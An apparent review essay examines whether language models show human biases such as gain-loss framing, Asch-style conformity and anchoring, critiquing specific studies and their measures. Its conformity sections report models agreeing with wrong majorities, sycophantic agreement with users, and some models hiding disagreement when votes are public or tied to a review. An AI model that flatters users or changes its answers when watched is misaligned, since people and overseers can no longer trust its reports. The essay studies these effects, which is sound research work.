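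Both objections matter more for a language model than for a person, because the model learned its English from what people write. If writers tend to say "75% lean" when the beef is leaner than usual, the phrase will be correlated with good beef in the training text, and a model that predicts text well will learn that correlation. If "200 were saved" often appears in stories where more survivors turn up later, the model can learn that too. Its choices would then shift with the frame because the frame is evidence about the world, or at least about the kind of text it is reading. The model could also produce the same shift by associating "die" with words of alarm, or by repeating what people chose in published experiments.

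Researchers could separate the first of these possibilities from the others by stating in the prompt that a coin toss decided whether the outcomes would appear as gains or losses, so the speaker's choice of wording reveals nothing. If the model's answers still shift with the wording, that is better evidence of a framing effect in the strict sense, provided the model takes the statement into account. None of the experiments on models described below included such a statement.

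### Early tests on GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Jones and Steinhardt also tested a 2022 version of GPT-3 (davinci-002) on the disease problem itself. Their prompts said that "exactly" 200 people would be saved or "exactly" 400 would die, which addresses Mandel's objection. They varied the population size and the share of people the sure option saves, and kept the probability in the gamble equal to that share. They also varied the order and labels of the options, for a total of 704 prompts.

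| Chance that the gamble saves everyone | Chose the gamble, "saved" wording | Chose the gamble, "die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Below one half | 11.3% | 60.0% |
| One half | 21.9% | 46.9% |
| Above one half | 84.4% | 93.8% |

Tversky and Kahneman's students, who saw only a one-third chance, took the gamble 28% of the time when the options were described as lives saved and 78% when they were described as deaths. GPT-3's results are similar in the top row but quite different in the bottom one, where the gap shrinks to 9 points because the model gambles under either wording. Both options have the same expected number of survivors in every prompt, so the expected outcome does not explain why GPT-3 gambles more often in the bottom row. Jones and Steinhardt suspect that people would do the same, but they had no human data to check this. A match at one probability is weak evidence that GPT-3 and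 people share the same property, since many different patterns of choice could produce the same result at that probability.

Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, tested attribute framing instead of the disease problem because that problem was probably in ChatGPT's training data. They described a medicine given to 100 patients, saying either that 70 improved or that 30 did not show any improvement. They then asked ChatGPT, which was running on GPT-3.5, how a hypothetical doctor would rate the medicine from 1 to 7. It gave a 5 in all 11 trials with the positive wording and a 4 in all 11 with the negative wording. People who imagined being the doctor gave an average rating of 5.2 with the positive wording and 4.6 with the negative.

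The change in wording shifted ChatGPT's average answer by 1 point and the human average by 0.6, but these figures alone don't establish which effect was larger. Psychologists often judge the size of an effect against how much people's answers vary, and by that measure the human difference is about 0.85 standard deviations. ChatGPT gave the same answer every time it saw a given wording, so its standard deviation was zero and the measure is undefined. Its 22 answers amount to one answer per wording, and a thousand more identical answers would add almost nothing.

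The whole-number scale also hides the size of the framing effect. Suppose ChatGPT's answer is an underlying evaluation rounded to the nearest point. Evaluations of 4.51 and 4.49 would produce a 5 and a 4 every time, and so would 5.4 and 3.6, so the true difference could be anything from almost nothing to almost 2 points. The experiment shows that the wording changed ChatGPT's answer to this prompt, but not whether ChatGPT was more or less susceptible to framing than people are.

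### Framing in high-stakes advice

The more recent studies use many more scenarios. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues wrote 240 in which a user asks for advice about health, money, education, work or a legal matter. In one, the user is considering putting $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. The prompt gives either a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome or a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario has four probabilities and three wordings, one of them neutral, for a total of 2,880 prompts. The model gives a recommendation of yes, no or "uncertain" and rates the risk from 1 to 5.

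Across seven models, the recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of cases. Direct reversals between yes and no occurred in only 0.63% of cases, so counting only reversals would miss nearly all of the changes. In 1,301 of the 2,153 changes, the model was uncertain after the gain wording and advised against the action after the loss wording. In another 681, it went from yes to uncertain. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often (63.3% of cases) and Qwen3-VL-235B least often (21.6%), with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 22.8%.

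Ordinary randomness does not explain the changes. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, while answers to opposite wordings disagreed 34.3%. This strongly supports the behavioural claim.

It is less clear whether this is a framing effect in the strict sense. The two probabilities are exact complements, but the user states them, and a friend who hears "there's a 40% chance it won't work" may reasonably infer that the speaker has doubts and give more cautious advice. The prompts also omit how much the user stands to gain or lose, so the adviser has to infer a good deal from tone.

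Zhang and colleagues cut the disagreement to 6.7% by rewriting the probability in a standard form that gives both figures, the 60% and the 40%. The rewritten sentence is the same whichever wording the user began with, so the model receives the same words both times, and random variation alone would produce about 6.7% disagreement. A product could usefully rewrite users' questions this way, but the result is little evidence about the models, because the procedure removes the frames without changing the models' sensitivity to them. Instructing the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the phrasing is a better test because it leaves the frames in place, and it reduced disagreement only to 22.8%.

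### Does more information weaken the effect?

In the disease problem, the respondent knows almost nothing except what the frame presents. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (November 2026) asked whether the wording matters less when a respondent can read more. They wrote four problems with the structure of the disease problem, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, and gave each one to the models in both frames. Seven cards gave details such as cost, timing and the worst case, and a model could read at most two, three or four of them before choosing, depending on the condition. In another condition, it had no cards.

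The table gives the gap in percentage points between how often a model chose the safe option under gain wording and under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

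Without cards, every model showed a large effect in the human direction. The fall from the first column to the second is harder to interpret, because the prompt changed format when cards became available and most of the details on the cards count against the gamble. Under gain wording, the models already chose the safe option at least 83% of the time, so a general push toward safety could raise that figure only a little, but it could raise the figure under loss wording a lot. The gap would then narrow even if the models were as sensitive to the frame as before. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge this problem and note that solving it would require cards balanced between the options.

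In their results, nearly all of the gap that remained when GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had cards came from one famous problem, the outbreak version in which "400 people will die for certain". GPT-4.1 chose the safe option there in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%, while both chose it in at least 96.7% of runs in every other scenario. The models may have recognised the textbook problem and reproduced the textbook answer, or deaths may affect their choices in a way that lost equipment does not. Mandel's objection also applies, because the matching gain version gives only the number of people saved.

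The 198 students in the study could open up to four cards. Those who opened none or one chose the safe option in 69% of gain problems and 49% of loss problems. Those who opened all four chose it in 67% and 61%. This resembles the pattern in some of the models. However, the students saw the outbreak and the fund only as gains and the storm and the wildfire only as losses, always in that order, and they opened fewer cards in the later problems. The 19-point gap could therefore come from topic, order or fatigue as well as wording, so it can't serve as a human benchmark for the models' gaps of 27 to 79 points.

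### The apparent immunity of reasoning models

Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models, but cited a finding that gain and loss wording largely doesn't affect them. The finding comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (February 2026), in which Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik gave simple gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other reasoning models nearly always chose the option with the higher expected payoff. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so less reliably, and were affected by the order of the options and by requests for an explanation. Comparisons within families of open models, such as the instruction-tuned and "thinking" versions of Qwen3-30B, suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference.

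The result on framing does not follow from this, because the study's two frames are not equivalent. One of the three gain problems offers a choice between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain gain of 3,500. Its loss version offers a choice between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. Anyone would rather be in the first situation. An equivalent loss version would give the respondent 5,000 first, then offer a choice between a 20% chance of losing all of it and a certain loss of 1,500.

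Ge and colleagues scored consistency as

frame consistency = 1 − the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|,

where p is the share of answers that choose a given option, for example the gamble. The formula rewards a respondent for switching options when gains become losses. That suits someone who maximises expected payoff, for whom the gamble is better in the gain version (4,000 against 3,500) and worse in the loss version. But consider what other respondents would score on this problem.

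| Respondent | Takes the gamble for gains | Takes the gamble for losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Plays safe with gains, gambles with losses | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Always gambles | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The second respondent behaves as most people do in the disease problem and gets a perfect score. The third ignores gain and loss wording entirely and gets the lowest score. Ge and colleagues were surprised that people seemed less sensitive to framing than conversational models, but this formula can produce that result even if people are not less sensitive. The reasoning models' high scores show clearly that they calculate expected payoffs accurately, which is a separate question from how framing affects them.

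Skill at calculating payoffs also doesn't determine what these models would do in the disease problem. Both options there have the same expected number of survivors, so a model that maximises that number has no reason to prefer either, and the wording could still affect its choice. Reasoning models did respond to the frame in the advice study, where the prompt gives no payoffs to calculate. GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33.4% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that Ge and colleagues found insensitive to framing, changed its recommendation in 32.6%, but in only 14.1% in a smaller follow-up with conversational prompts.

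### Three ways to be consistent

A reasoning model may choose the same option under two truly equivalent descriptions for different reasons. It may have no tendency to respond to the frame. It may have that tendency, but work out that 400 deaths among 600 people leave 200 survivors, and answer from the result. Or it may recognise the problem as a well-known trap and give the answer it has learned to associate with that problem.

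An experiment could separate these explanations by starting from problems with complete descriptions and equal expected outcomes, so that neither a missing number nor a better average decides the choice. To test for recognition, the researcher would first find which option the model usually picks in the disease problem, then keep the familiar text but change the figures so that the other option saves 100 more lives on average. A model that answers from memory will tend to stay with its usual option, while one that calculates will switch. Recognition also predicts a framing effect in unfamiliar problems with the same structure.

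The researcher could test for calculation by making the equivalence harder to work out, for example by giving the deaths as a fraction of one group and the survivors as a fraction of another. If calculation has been preventing a framing effect, the model's choices should shift toward the frame as the conversion gets harder. Random errors alone would not be evidence of this, since they should be equally common in both directions. If the model has no tendency to follow the frame, its choices should stay the same or become noisier without shifting. The researcher should also give the test to a conversational model from the same family, to confirm that these problems can produce a framing effect at all.

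If calculation is the explanation, whether the model "has" the bias depends on how susceptibility to framing is defined. If it means a disposition to make different final choices, a model that always works out the equivalence does not have it. It could also mean an initial pull that reasoning may or may not overcome, as when a person feels drawn to the gamble, does the sum and decides against it. Running one model with its reasoning on and off would begin to distinguish the two. Chandramouli and Gernand ran Gemini 2.5 Flash only with reasoning off, and found a gap of 27 points without cards.

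## Conformity: when a model adopts the majority's wrong answer

Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) distinguishes two kinds of influence that can make a person conform to a group. Informational influence leads someone to accept what others say as evidence about reality, as when a traveller who doesn't know the right platform follows the other passengers. Normative influence leads someone to meet other people's expectations, usually to gain acceptance or avoid rejection. A guest who dislikes the soup may praise it because everyone else has.

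The difference matters for language models because yielding to informational influence is often sensible. A model that ignores what seven other people concluded is ignoring evidence. Normative influence requires a stake in what the group thinks, and it isn't obvious that a model answering a single prompt has one.

### Why Asch used an easy task

If a question is hard, seven people who agree on the answer probably know something. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, therefore used an easy question about the lengths of lines. The majority chose lines that were wrong by 0.75 to 1.75 inches, an error people almost never made when they judged alone. Since participants could see the answer for themselves, they had little to learn from the group, and yielding looked more like a response to pressure.

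Deutsch and Gerard doubted that this removed informational influence. Each participant knew that the question had one correct answer and that the others were looking at the same lines and trying to get it right. He would have had every reason to trust their answers if he could not see the lines himself, so he had two reliable sources, their answers and his own eyes, that contradicted each other.

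Deutsch and Gerard tried to isolate normative influence by varying how much the group mattered to the participant. Students who sat face to face with three accomplices made an average of 7.08 errors on 24 misleading trials. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button averaged 5.92, although some of them had not realised that their answers were anonymous. In a third version, also behind partitions, the groups with the fewest errors were promised theatre tickets. The average rose to 12.47, and seven of the 15 students mentioned an obligation to the others. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the rise to normative influence, but a prize for accuracy could also make the others' answers more believable, so it is hard to separate normative from informational influence even in people.

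### What changes in a prompt

A text version of Asch's task removes the conflict between what participants see and what others say, because the model receives both the description of the lines and the other participants' answers as words in a prompt. Most researchers have therefore replaced the lines with quiz questions that the model answers correctly when alone. But one correct answer doesn't show that the model was as sure as a person looking at two lines of different lengths, because a model at temperature zero gives its most probable answer, which may have a probability of only 40%.

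A model may also switch to the majority's answer for reasons other than normative conformity. It may be treating the other answers as evidence, which is informational influence. It may be copying, because an answer that appears seven times in a prompt is a likely continuation of that prompt, whoever gave it. Or it may be sycophantic, tending to agree with the user's views whether or not they are true.

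Sycophancy is still a possible explanation even though the participants are not the user, because their answers normally appear in the user's message. In the prompts from *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026), the user says they asked nine experts, who all answered "NO". A model trained to satisfy users might take this as a hint about the answer the user expects.

### Scripted majorities

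Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-9B. For factual questions, they kept only those that a model answered correctly alone. They then placed the model last in a dialogue in which one to nine participants all gave the same wrong answer. Every model conformed to some degree, and conformity generally rose with the number of participants. In a control version with the same dialogue format, the participants gave randomly chosen wrong answers. Adding more of them barely affected Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the effect came from the participants' agreement rather than the format.

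The models also conformed more when they had been less confident alone. Across the 57 subjects of one test, the correlation between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy and its conformity was −0.78. This pattern is consistent both with weighing the majority's answers as evidence and with copying them. Other answers are more useful as evidence when the model's own are less reliable, and a small effect of repetition is enough to change an uncertain answer.

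A second manipulation distinguishes these explanations better. Zhu and colleagues replaced the list of identical answers with one line in which an organiser said that all previous participants had chosen B. The evidence was the same, but the answer appeared once instead of many times, and conformity fell substantially. If conformity came only from weighing testimony, it should have stayed about the same. For one example question, they measured the model's attention and found it concentrated on the repeated letter. Copying therefore probably explains a good part of the effect in these small models.

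Their results fit less well with the idea that models conform because training taught them to please people. Instruction tuning reduced conformity in all four families and also reduced sycophancy in Llama-3-8B. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question, the base model agreed 63% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 25%. A base model hasn't been trained on people's ratings, so training to please people can't explain its agreement. It may agree because, in ordinary text, a suggested answer is often followed by the same answer.

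Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a larger benchmark called BenchForm, with 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions and 11 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Each model answered alone and then after six scripted agents. In the Wrong Guidance condition, the agents simply give a wrong answer. In the Trust condition, they answer several earlier questions correctly before giving a wrong answer to the last one. In the Doubt condition, they answer the earlier questions wrongly and the last one correctly. The conformity rate for these conditions is

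conformity rate = questions right alone and wrong with the group / questions right alone.

For the largest model in each of five families, the average rate was 23.5% under Wrong Guidance, 31.3% under Trust and 47.2% under Doubt. Rates varied widely between models; under Wrong Guidance, Qwen2-7B's was 95.3% and Llama3.1-70B's was 9.2%.

The highest of those averages, from the Doubt condition, measures how often models moved away from the group. The agents' final answer in that condition is correct, so a model that was right alone and is now wrong has disagreed with them. Weng and colleagues may be right that the model learned to distrust the agents in the earlier rounds, but this behavior is closer to the opposite of what Asch observed. The formula also counts every new error, including answers that no agent gave. For Wrong Guidance and Trust, the conformity rate is therefore an upper limit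 on the share of questions on which the model adopted the majority's answer.

### Before and after a manufactured consensus

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) asked a few questions hundreds of times, since one answer per question can't show how close a model was to changing its answer. The trials used ten sentences with a missing word and ran in October 2026 on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon.

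Each model first filled each blank 100 times in its own words. The researchers then made multiple-choice questions that paired the model's most frequent word with another word. Some of these were words the model had also written in at least 5% of its trials. Others were words it had never written, with a meaning near to its favourite, somewhat similar or very different. The model answered each question 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that one, two, five or ten participants had all chosen the word that it chose less often. The measure is

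conformity shift = share choosing that word with the group − share choosing it alone.

When ten participants had chosen a word, the average shift toward it was 49 percentage points if the model had written the word itself, 30 if it was a near synonym, 24 if its meaning was partly similar, and 0 if its meaning was very different. In one sentence, Tom is usually (blank) around his classmates but volunteers to give a speech. GPT-6 Sol preferred "shy". It chose "bashful" in 13% of trials alone and in 75% when ten participants had chosen it, but it never chose "confident", no matter how many participants did.

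Rajasekaran and Vasileiou use "informational" for the shift toward words a model had already written and describe the shift toward the other words as closer to "normative", though they say they aren't claiming that a model feels pressure. The second label doesn't fit well. "Bashful" is a good answer that GPT-6 Sol happened not to write, and a respondent with no strong preference between two synonyms might take the group's choice as evidence of which one fits the sentence better. In the condition most like Asch's, where the group gives a clearly wrong answer, the models hardly ever followed the group, whereas Asch's participants did so in more than a third of their answers.

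These results are also evidence against simple copying, at least in current models. If repetition is enough, ten repetitions of "confident" should make that word more likely. Larger groups also didn't always have more effect. For example, GPT-6 Sol's average shifts were smaller with ten participants than with five. In one case, a model was less likely to choose a word after the group had chosen it. It chose "deserted" over "empty" for a gallery in 43% of trials when it answered alone, but in only 2% when ten participants had chosen "deserted".

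### When the evidence cancels out

If the evidence for two answers is exactly balanced, it gives no reason to prefer the group's answer. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) uses this idea, which comes from experiments in behavioural economics, to test nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In each trial, a model received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers.

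In the investment task, for example, the model has to say whether a startup suits venture capital or conservative investors, and each is equally likely at the outset. The private clue, that the product could disrupt its market, points to venture capital and is right 70% of the time. One adviser, who is also right 70% of the time, says conservative. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of venture capital are

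(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 1,

so the posterior probability, the probability after taking both pieces of evidence into account, is 0.5. A respondent who follows only the evidence has no reason to prefer either answer. One who gives extra weight to the group should choose the adviser's answer more than half the time.

In the investment task, the models sided with their private clue in 61% of these balanced trials. They did so in 54% of trials in a medical task, where each source was right two thirds of the time. In a legal task, where each source was right only 55% of the time, they sided with their clue in 40% of trials and followed the advisers in the other 60%. The researchers interpret this as normative-like influence that appears when uncertainty is high.

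The tilt is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. The standard deviations were about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If they describe differences between the nine models, each average has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so none of the three figures is clearly different from 50%.

A second analysis used all the trials to estimate how much weight the models gave each source, where 1 is the correct weight under Bayes' rule. In the legal task, the private clue had a weight of 0.81 and the advisers had weights of about 1.55. This is stronger evidence that the models favoured the advisers, but the excess is small in practice. Giving a weight of 1.55 to an adviser who is right 55% of the time is like treating them as right about 58% of the time. The extra weight might reflect a prior that legal experts are more accurate than stated in the prompt.

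Even a clear tilt would show only that something other than the stated evidence affected the choice. The advisers' decisions come after the private clue, so a model that gives more weight to recent text would favour them. The legal task differs from the investment task in both subject and uncertainty, and a model's answers may depend on how it weighs a lack of direct evidence about a defendant. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* leaves open whether the models reproduce a pattern in human text or have learned to give agreeable answers.

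### Named ballots and performance reviews

A more direct approach is to change the social stakes while keeping the evidence the same. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) does this with a question that has no correct answer. A group of 20 must vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt tells the model that it privately prefers one fruit and that the colleagues it asked prefer the other. The model then votes, with 120 trials per condition.

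The researchers varied how public the vote was with one sentence describing the ballot as either secret or named and visible to all. To vary evaluation, they kept the named ballot and added that the vote either would or would not count in the model's performance review. To vary whether the relationships would continue, they described the colleagues as either regular team members or temporary collaborators the model would not work with again.

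When four colleagues disagreed with them, four of the six models conformed more under the named ballot than under the secret one. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the ballot but conformed much more when the vote counted in its review. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 responded to all three changes: the named ballot, the review and a continuing relationship. Llama-3.1-70B already voted with its colleagues every time under the named ballot, so a continuing relationship could not raise its rate of conformity. Llama-3.1-8B responded to none of the three changes.

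This is good evidence that some models hide disagreement when their votes are public, a behavioural claim that the quiz experiments can't support. A named ballot gives a model no information about which fruit would look better, so evidence about the fruit doesn't explain the change. Copying doesn't explain it either, because the colleagues' answers appear equally often in both versions. Anyone who builds a system in which models vote publicly should expect some of them to behave this way.

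But a model that has only learned how people behave under pressure would produce the same data. Novels, advice columns and psychology textbooks often show employees going along with their colleagues when the boss is watching. The prompt casts the model as such an employee, with a name, a preference, a team and a review. A model that gives this story a plausible continuation will vote with the group more often when the stakes are higher, even if nothing in it corresponds to wanting acceptance. The wording of the review condition suggests this, because it never says that agreeing will earn a better review, so the model has to infer that from what it has learned about offices.

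A researcher could test this explanation by asking each model to predict how a typical employee would vote in the same situations. If the predictions rise and fall with the model's own votes, knowledge of human behaviour is enough to explain the votes. If GPT-5.1 predicted that a typical employee would give in to the majority under a named ballot, but voted independently itself, its votes would need another explanation.

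Bito and colleagues also subtracted Llama-3.1-70B's activations under the secret ballot from those under the named one. They did the same for an informational difference, whether or not the colleagues in the prompt had inspected the room. Up to about the 25th layer, the two sets of differences pointed in different directions. Bito and colleagues suggest that the model represents the two kinds of conformity differently. However, one pair of prompts differs in words about ballots and the other in words about walls and lighting, so the directions would differ in the early layers even if neither change in wording affected the vote.

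### Changing who gave the answers

Deutsch and Gerard observed that a person may also change a judgement because a trusted measuring instrument gives a different reading, and that this could hardly count as normative influence. Their example suggests a thought experiment in which a model usually answers a question correctly when asked alone, and gives one particular wrong answer in only 2% of runs. A researcher then shows the model that wrong answer seven times, attributing the answers to seven people, seven other models or a random generator.

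| Wrong answers from people | From other models | From a random generator | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 30% | The model copies the repeated answer, or takes it as a hint from the user |
| 30% | 30% | 2% | The model treats the answers as evidence and trusts both sources equally |
| 30% | 10% | 2% | It trusts people more, or responds to their approval |
| 10% | 30% | 2% | It trusts other models more, or sides with its own group |

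The prompt should say that the generator picked once and displayed the result seven times. If it instead picked independently among four options each time, the chance of all seven picks matching would be 1 in 4,096, and a model might reasonably treat the picks as non-random.

If the generator has as much effect as people do, researchers can separate copying from sycophancy by having the user add, "I think these answers are wrong." A sycophantic model should then conform much less often, while a model that simply copies should change little. If people have more effect than other models, researchers need to separate trust from a desire for approval. They can tell the model that both sources were right on 60% of earlier questions, then vary whether the sources will see its reply. If the model is weighing evidence, the audience should make no difference. An audience effect would suggest that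 the model is seeking approval, although a model that has learned how people behave in front of others could show the same effect.

Asking a model which source it trusts is not a reliable way to learn which source it will follow. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and versions of Llama 3 and Claude 3 rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but bet on the algorithm more often. On a heart disease prediction task, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the human 35%.

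Researchers have run parts of this thought experiment, but not the condition with a random generator. Bajaj and Tiganj gave Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions with answers attributed to experts, friends or other language models. On reading comprehension, the models followed nine wrong experts 36.5% of the time and nine wrong language models 16.0%. Friends had about the same influence as language models. If the models were responding to the prospect of acceptance, we would expect friends to have more influence. The results fit better with the models treating the word "expert" as a sign of reliability.

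*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found that models conform more to their own group, a pattern that reliability doesn't easily explain. The researchers showed 12 open-weight models seven identical wrong answers from other participants on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's lines. The models adopted the wrong answer 17.4% of the time when the participants were labeled as AI assistants, 11.8% when they were labeled as human and 13.3% when they had no label. The human and unlabeled rates did not differ reliably. When the researchers assigned the models to a "blue" group for no stated reason, the models conformed 16.4% of the time with a blue majority and 4.2% with a green one.

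A group's colour is not evidence of its accuracy, so a model that only weighed evidence should ignore the colour. People are similarly swayed more by their own group and less by another. The models could have learned this pattern from descriptions of rival groups, or taken the unexplained label as a hint that the green answers were suspect. Asking the models to reason before answering cut conformity to the unlabelled majority from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of group labels.

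In the 2025 study with private clues and advisers, by contrast, human and AI advisers had almost identical weights. Those prompts stated each adviser's accuracy, using the same figure for humans and AIs. One explanation is that models use labels such as "expert" or "AI" to infer accuracy when the prompt doesn't state it, though this would not explain the effect of the colours.

Soffer and colleagues also added one dissenter who gave the correct answer, which had sharply reduced conformity in Asch's experiment. When the majority and the dissenter both belonged to the model's own group, conformity was 16.4%, compared with 16.7% when nobody dissented. When the dissenter came from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%. Zhu and colleagues had found that a dissenter reduced conformity in some of their smaller models, even when the dissenter was also wrong. The effect of a dissenter therefore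 varies between models and prompts, which one would not expect from Asch's results.

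## A bias as a group effect and a bias as a personal trait

Anchoring is one of the most dependable findings in psychology. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, reports an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remains large after a correction for publication bias. But the size of an average effect doesn't show whether people differ in how strongly they are anchored, or whether a test could tell them apart.

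### When everyone shifts by 20 units

Suppose a high anchor raises every person's estimate by exactly 20 units compared with a low one. A researcher measures each person's shift with some error, so the recorded shifts scatter around 20 with a standard deviation of 15. The average effect is 20/15, or 1.33, standard deviations, which is very large. Yet someone who scored 35 is no more susceptible than someone who scored 5. Their scores differ only because of measurement error, so a second test would rank people in a different order.

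Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the usual formula:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors).

A true score is the average a person would get over endless repetitions of the test. Here everyone's true score is 20, so the variance of true scores is zero and the reliability is 0/(0 + 225) = 0.

Now suppose that half the people don't move and the other half shift by 40, with the same measurement error. The average is still 20, but the variance of true scores is 400, so reliability rises to 400/625, or 0.64, and the susceptibility score becomes useful. The standardised effect, which is the usual measure of strength, nevertheless falls to 20/25, or 0.8, because the scores are more spread out.

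Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, drew attention to how often robust laboratory tasks give unreliable individual scores. This is partly because of how experimenters choose their tasks. A task on which everybody reacts alike gives a clear average from a small sample, so it tends to become a classic, but it is poor at ranking people. Krajcsi points out that some robust tasks are also reliable, so this is only a tendency.

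Asch's conformity experiment may be one of the exceptions. If every participant had had an independent 36.8% chance of yielding on each of the 12 critical trials, only about 0.4% would never have yielded. In fact, about a quarter never did. People clearly differed within the session, although that could partly be because someone who has given in once finds it awkward to stop. A second session with a different group would show whether the same people yield again.

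### Can a test identify people who anchor strongly?

In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, Weber and Röseler (2025) designed an experiment to measure that reliability. They asked 78 people, aged 14 to 67, general knowledge questions on deliberately varied subjects, from the weight of a polar bear to the number of sugar cubes in a bottle of cola. Each person saw nine high anchors and nine low ones, which were the true value multiplied or divided by 1.8. One of the 18 questions had an error in its units, which left 17.

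The anchors worked. They had a significant effect on 14 of the 17 questions, even though Weber and Röseler had explained anchoring to the participants beforehand and asked them to resist it. Effect sizes on those 14 ran from 0.60 to 1.67 standard deviations. (The article's text puts the lower end at 0.46, but its table shows that this figure belongs to the discarded question.)

They then scored each person in four ways. Take someone who saw the high anchor of 5,332 metres for the Zugspitze, a German mountain 2,962 metres high, and answered 4,000. The adjustment score is the estimate minus the anchor, or −1,332. The absolute adjustment is the same number without its sign. The 0–1 score is

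(estimate − anchor) / (true value − anchor),

which is 0 for a person who repeats the anchor and 1 for a person who gives the true value. Here it is 0.56. The fourth score is the same, except that anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 counts as 1.

They checked reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which rises when people who score high on some questions also score high on the others. Researchers usually want at least 0.70. Three of the four scores had a negative alpha, which means no reliability, and the fourth, the restricted 0–1 score, reached only 0.15. The two adjustment scores use the units of each question, kilometres for one and euros for another, so they were unlikely to be consistent. The 0–1 scores don't have that problem but did hardly better.

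The anchoring effect was clear across the group but gave little basis for ranking individuals, partly because each person saw each question with only one anchor. Someone who would have guessed 5,000 metres anyway looks strongly anchored after seeing 5,332 and hardly anchored after seeing 1,646. The score therefore mixes susceptibility to the anchor with the person's prior beliefs. The questions also differed in how much room they left for error. Plausible answers for the average height of a woman fall within a narrow range, but someone could plausibly think that Russia and the United States are thousands of kilometres apart. Finally, 78 people is a small sample for studying individual differences.

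Pooled data from many studies support this result. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) combined 41 studies with 9,825 participants and found that a person's scores on any two anchoring questions correlated at only 0.126 on average. With that correlation, a test needs about 17 questions to reach an alpha of 0.70. Weber and Röseler used 17 questions, but their best alpha implies an average correlation of about 0.01.

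Some of the pooled studies did have consistent scores, but mostly because the scores reflected something other than the bias. If all the anchors in a test are high, for example, a person who habitually gives large numbers will answer near the anchor every time. The score is reliable, but it measures that habit rather than anchoring.

### A first estimate, or a second anchor?

An obvious remedy is to find out what people think before they see the anchor. Teovanović (2019), in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, had 236 students answer 24 questions, then told them they would see the questions again and could change their answers if they wished. In the second round a computer set each student's anchors at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% above or below that student's own first answer. The score was the percentage by which the answer changed:

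score = 100 × (second estimate − first estimate) / first estimate,

with the sign reversed for low anchors. If a student first answers 50, sees 80 and then answers 60, the score is 20. When an answer moved away from the anchor or overshot it, Teovanović replaced the score with the nearest allowed value, which affected 17.5% of the scores.

This time alpha was 0.71. The average correlation between questions was still only 0.11, about the same as in the pooled studies, so it took 24 very weak questions to build a score consistent enough to compare with other traits. In the whole sample, the scores had almost no correlation with intelligence and a modest one with openness to experience (0.24). Among the 37 students who got at least one item right on a short test of reflective thinking, more intelligent students moved less (a correlation of −0.51), but this group was small and was selected with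 an unreliable three-item test.

Röseler and colleagues object that this procedure doesn't measure anchoring. People in the classic experiment see the anchor before giving any estimate, whereas here they give an estimate first, and that estimate may itself act as an anchor. The score then shows whether they keep their own number or move toward someone else's. Psychologists who study advice use almost the same procedure, and find that people differ reliably in how much advice they take.

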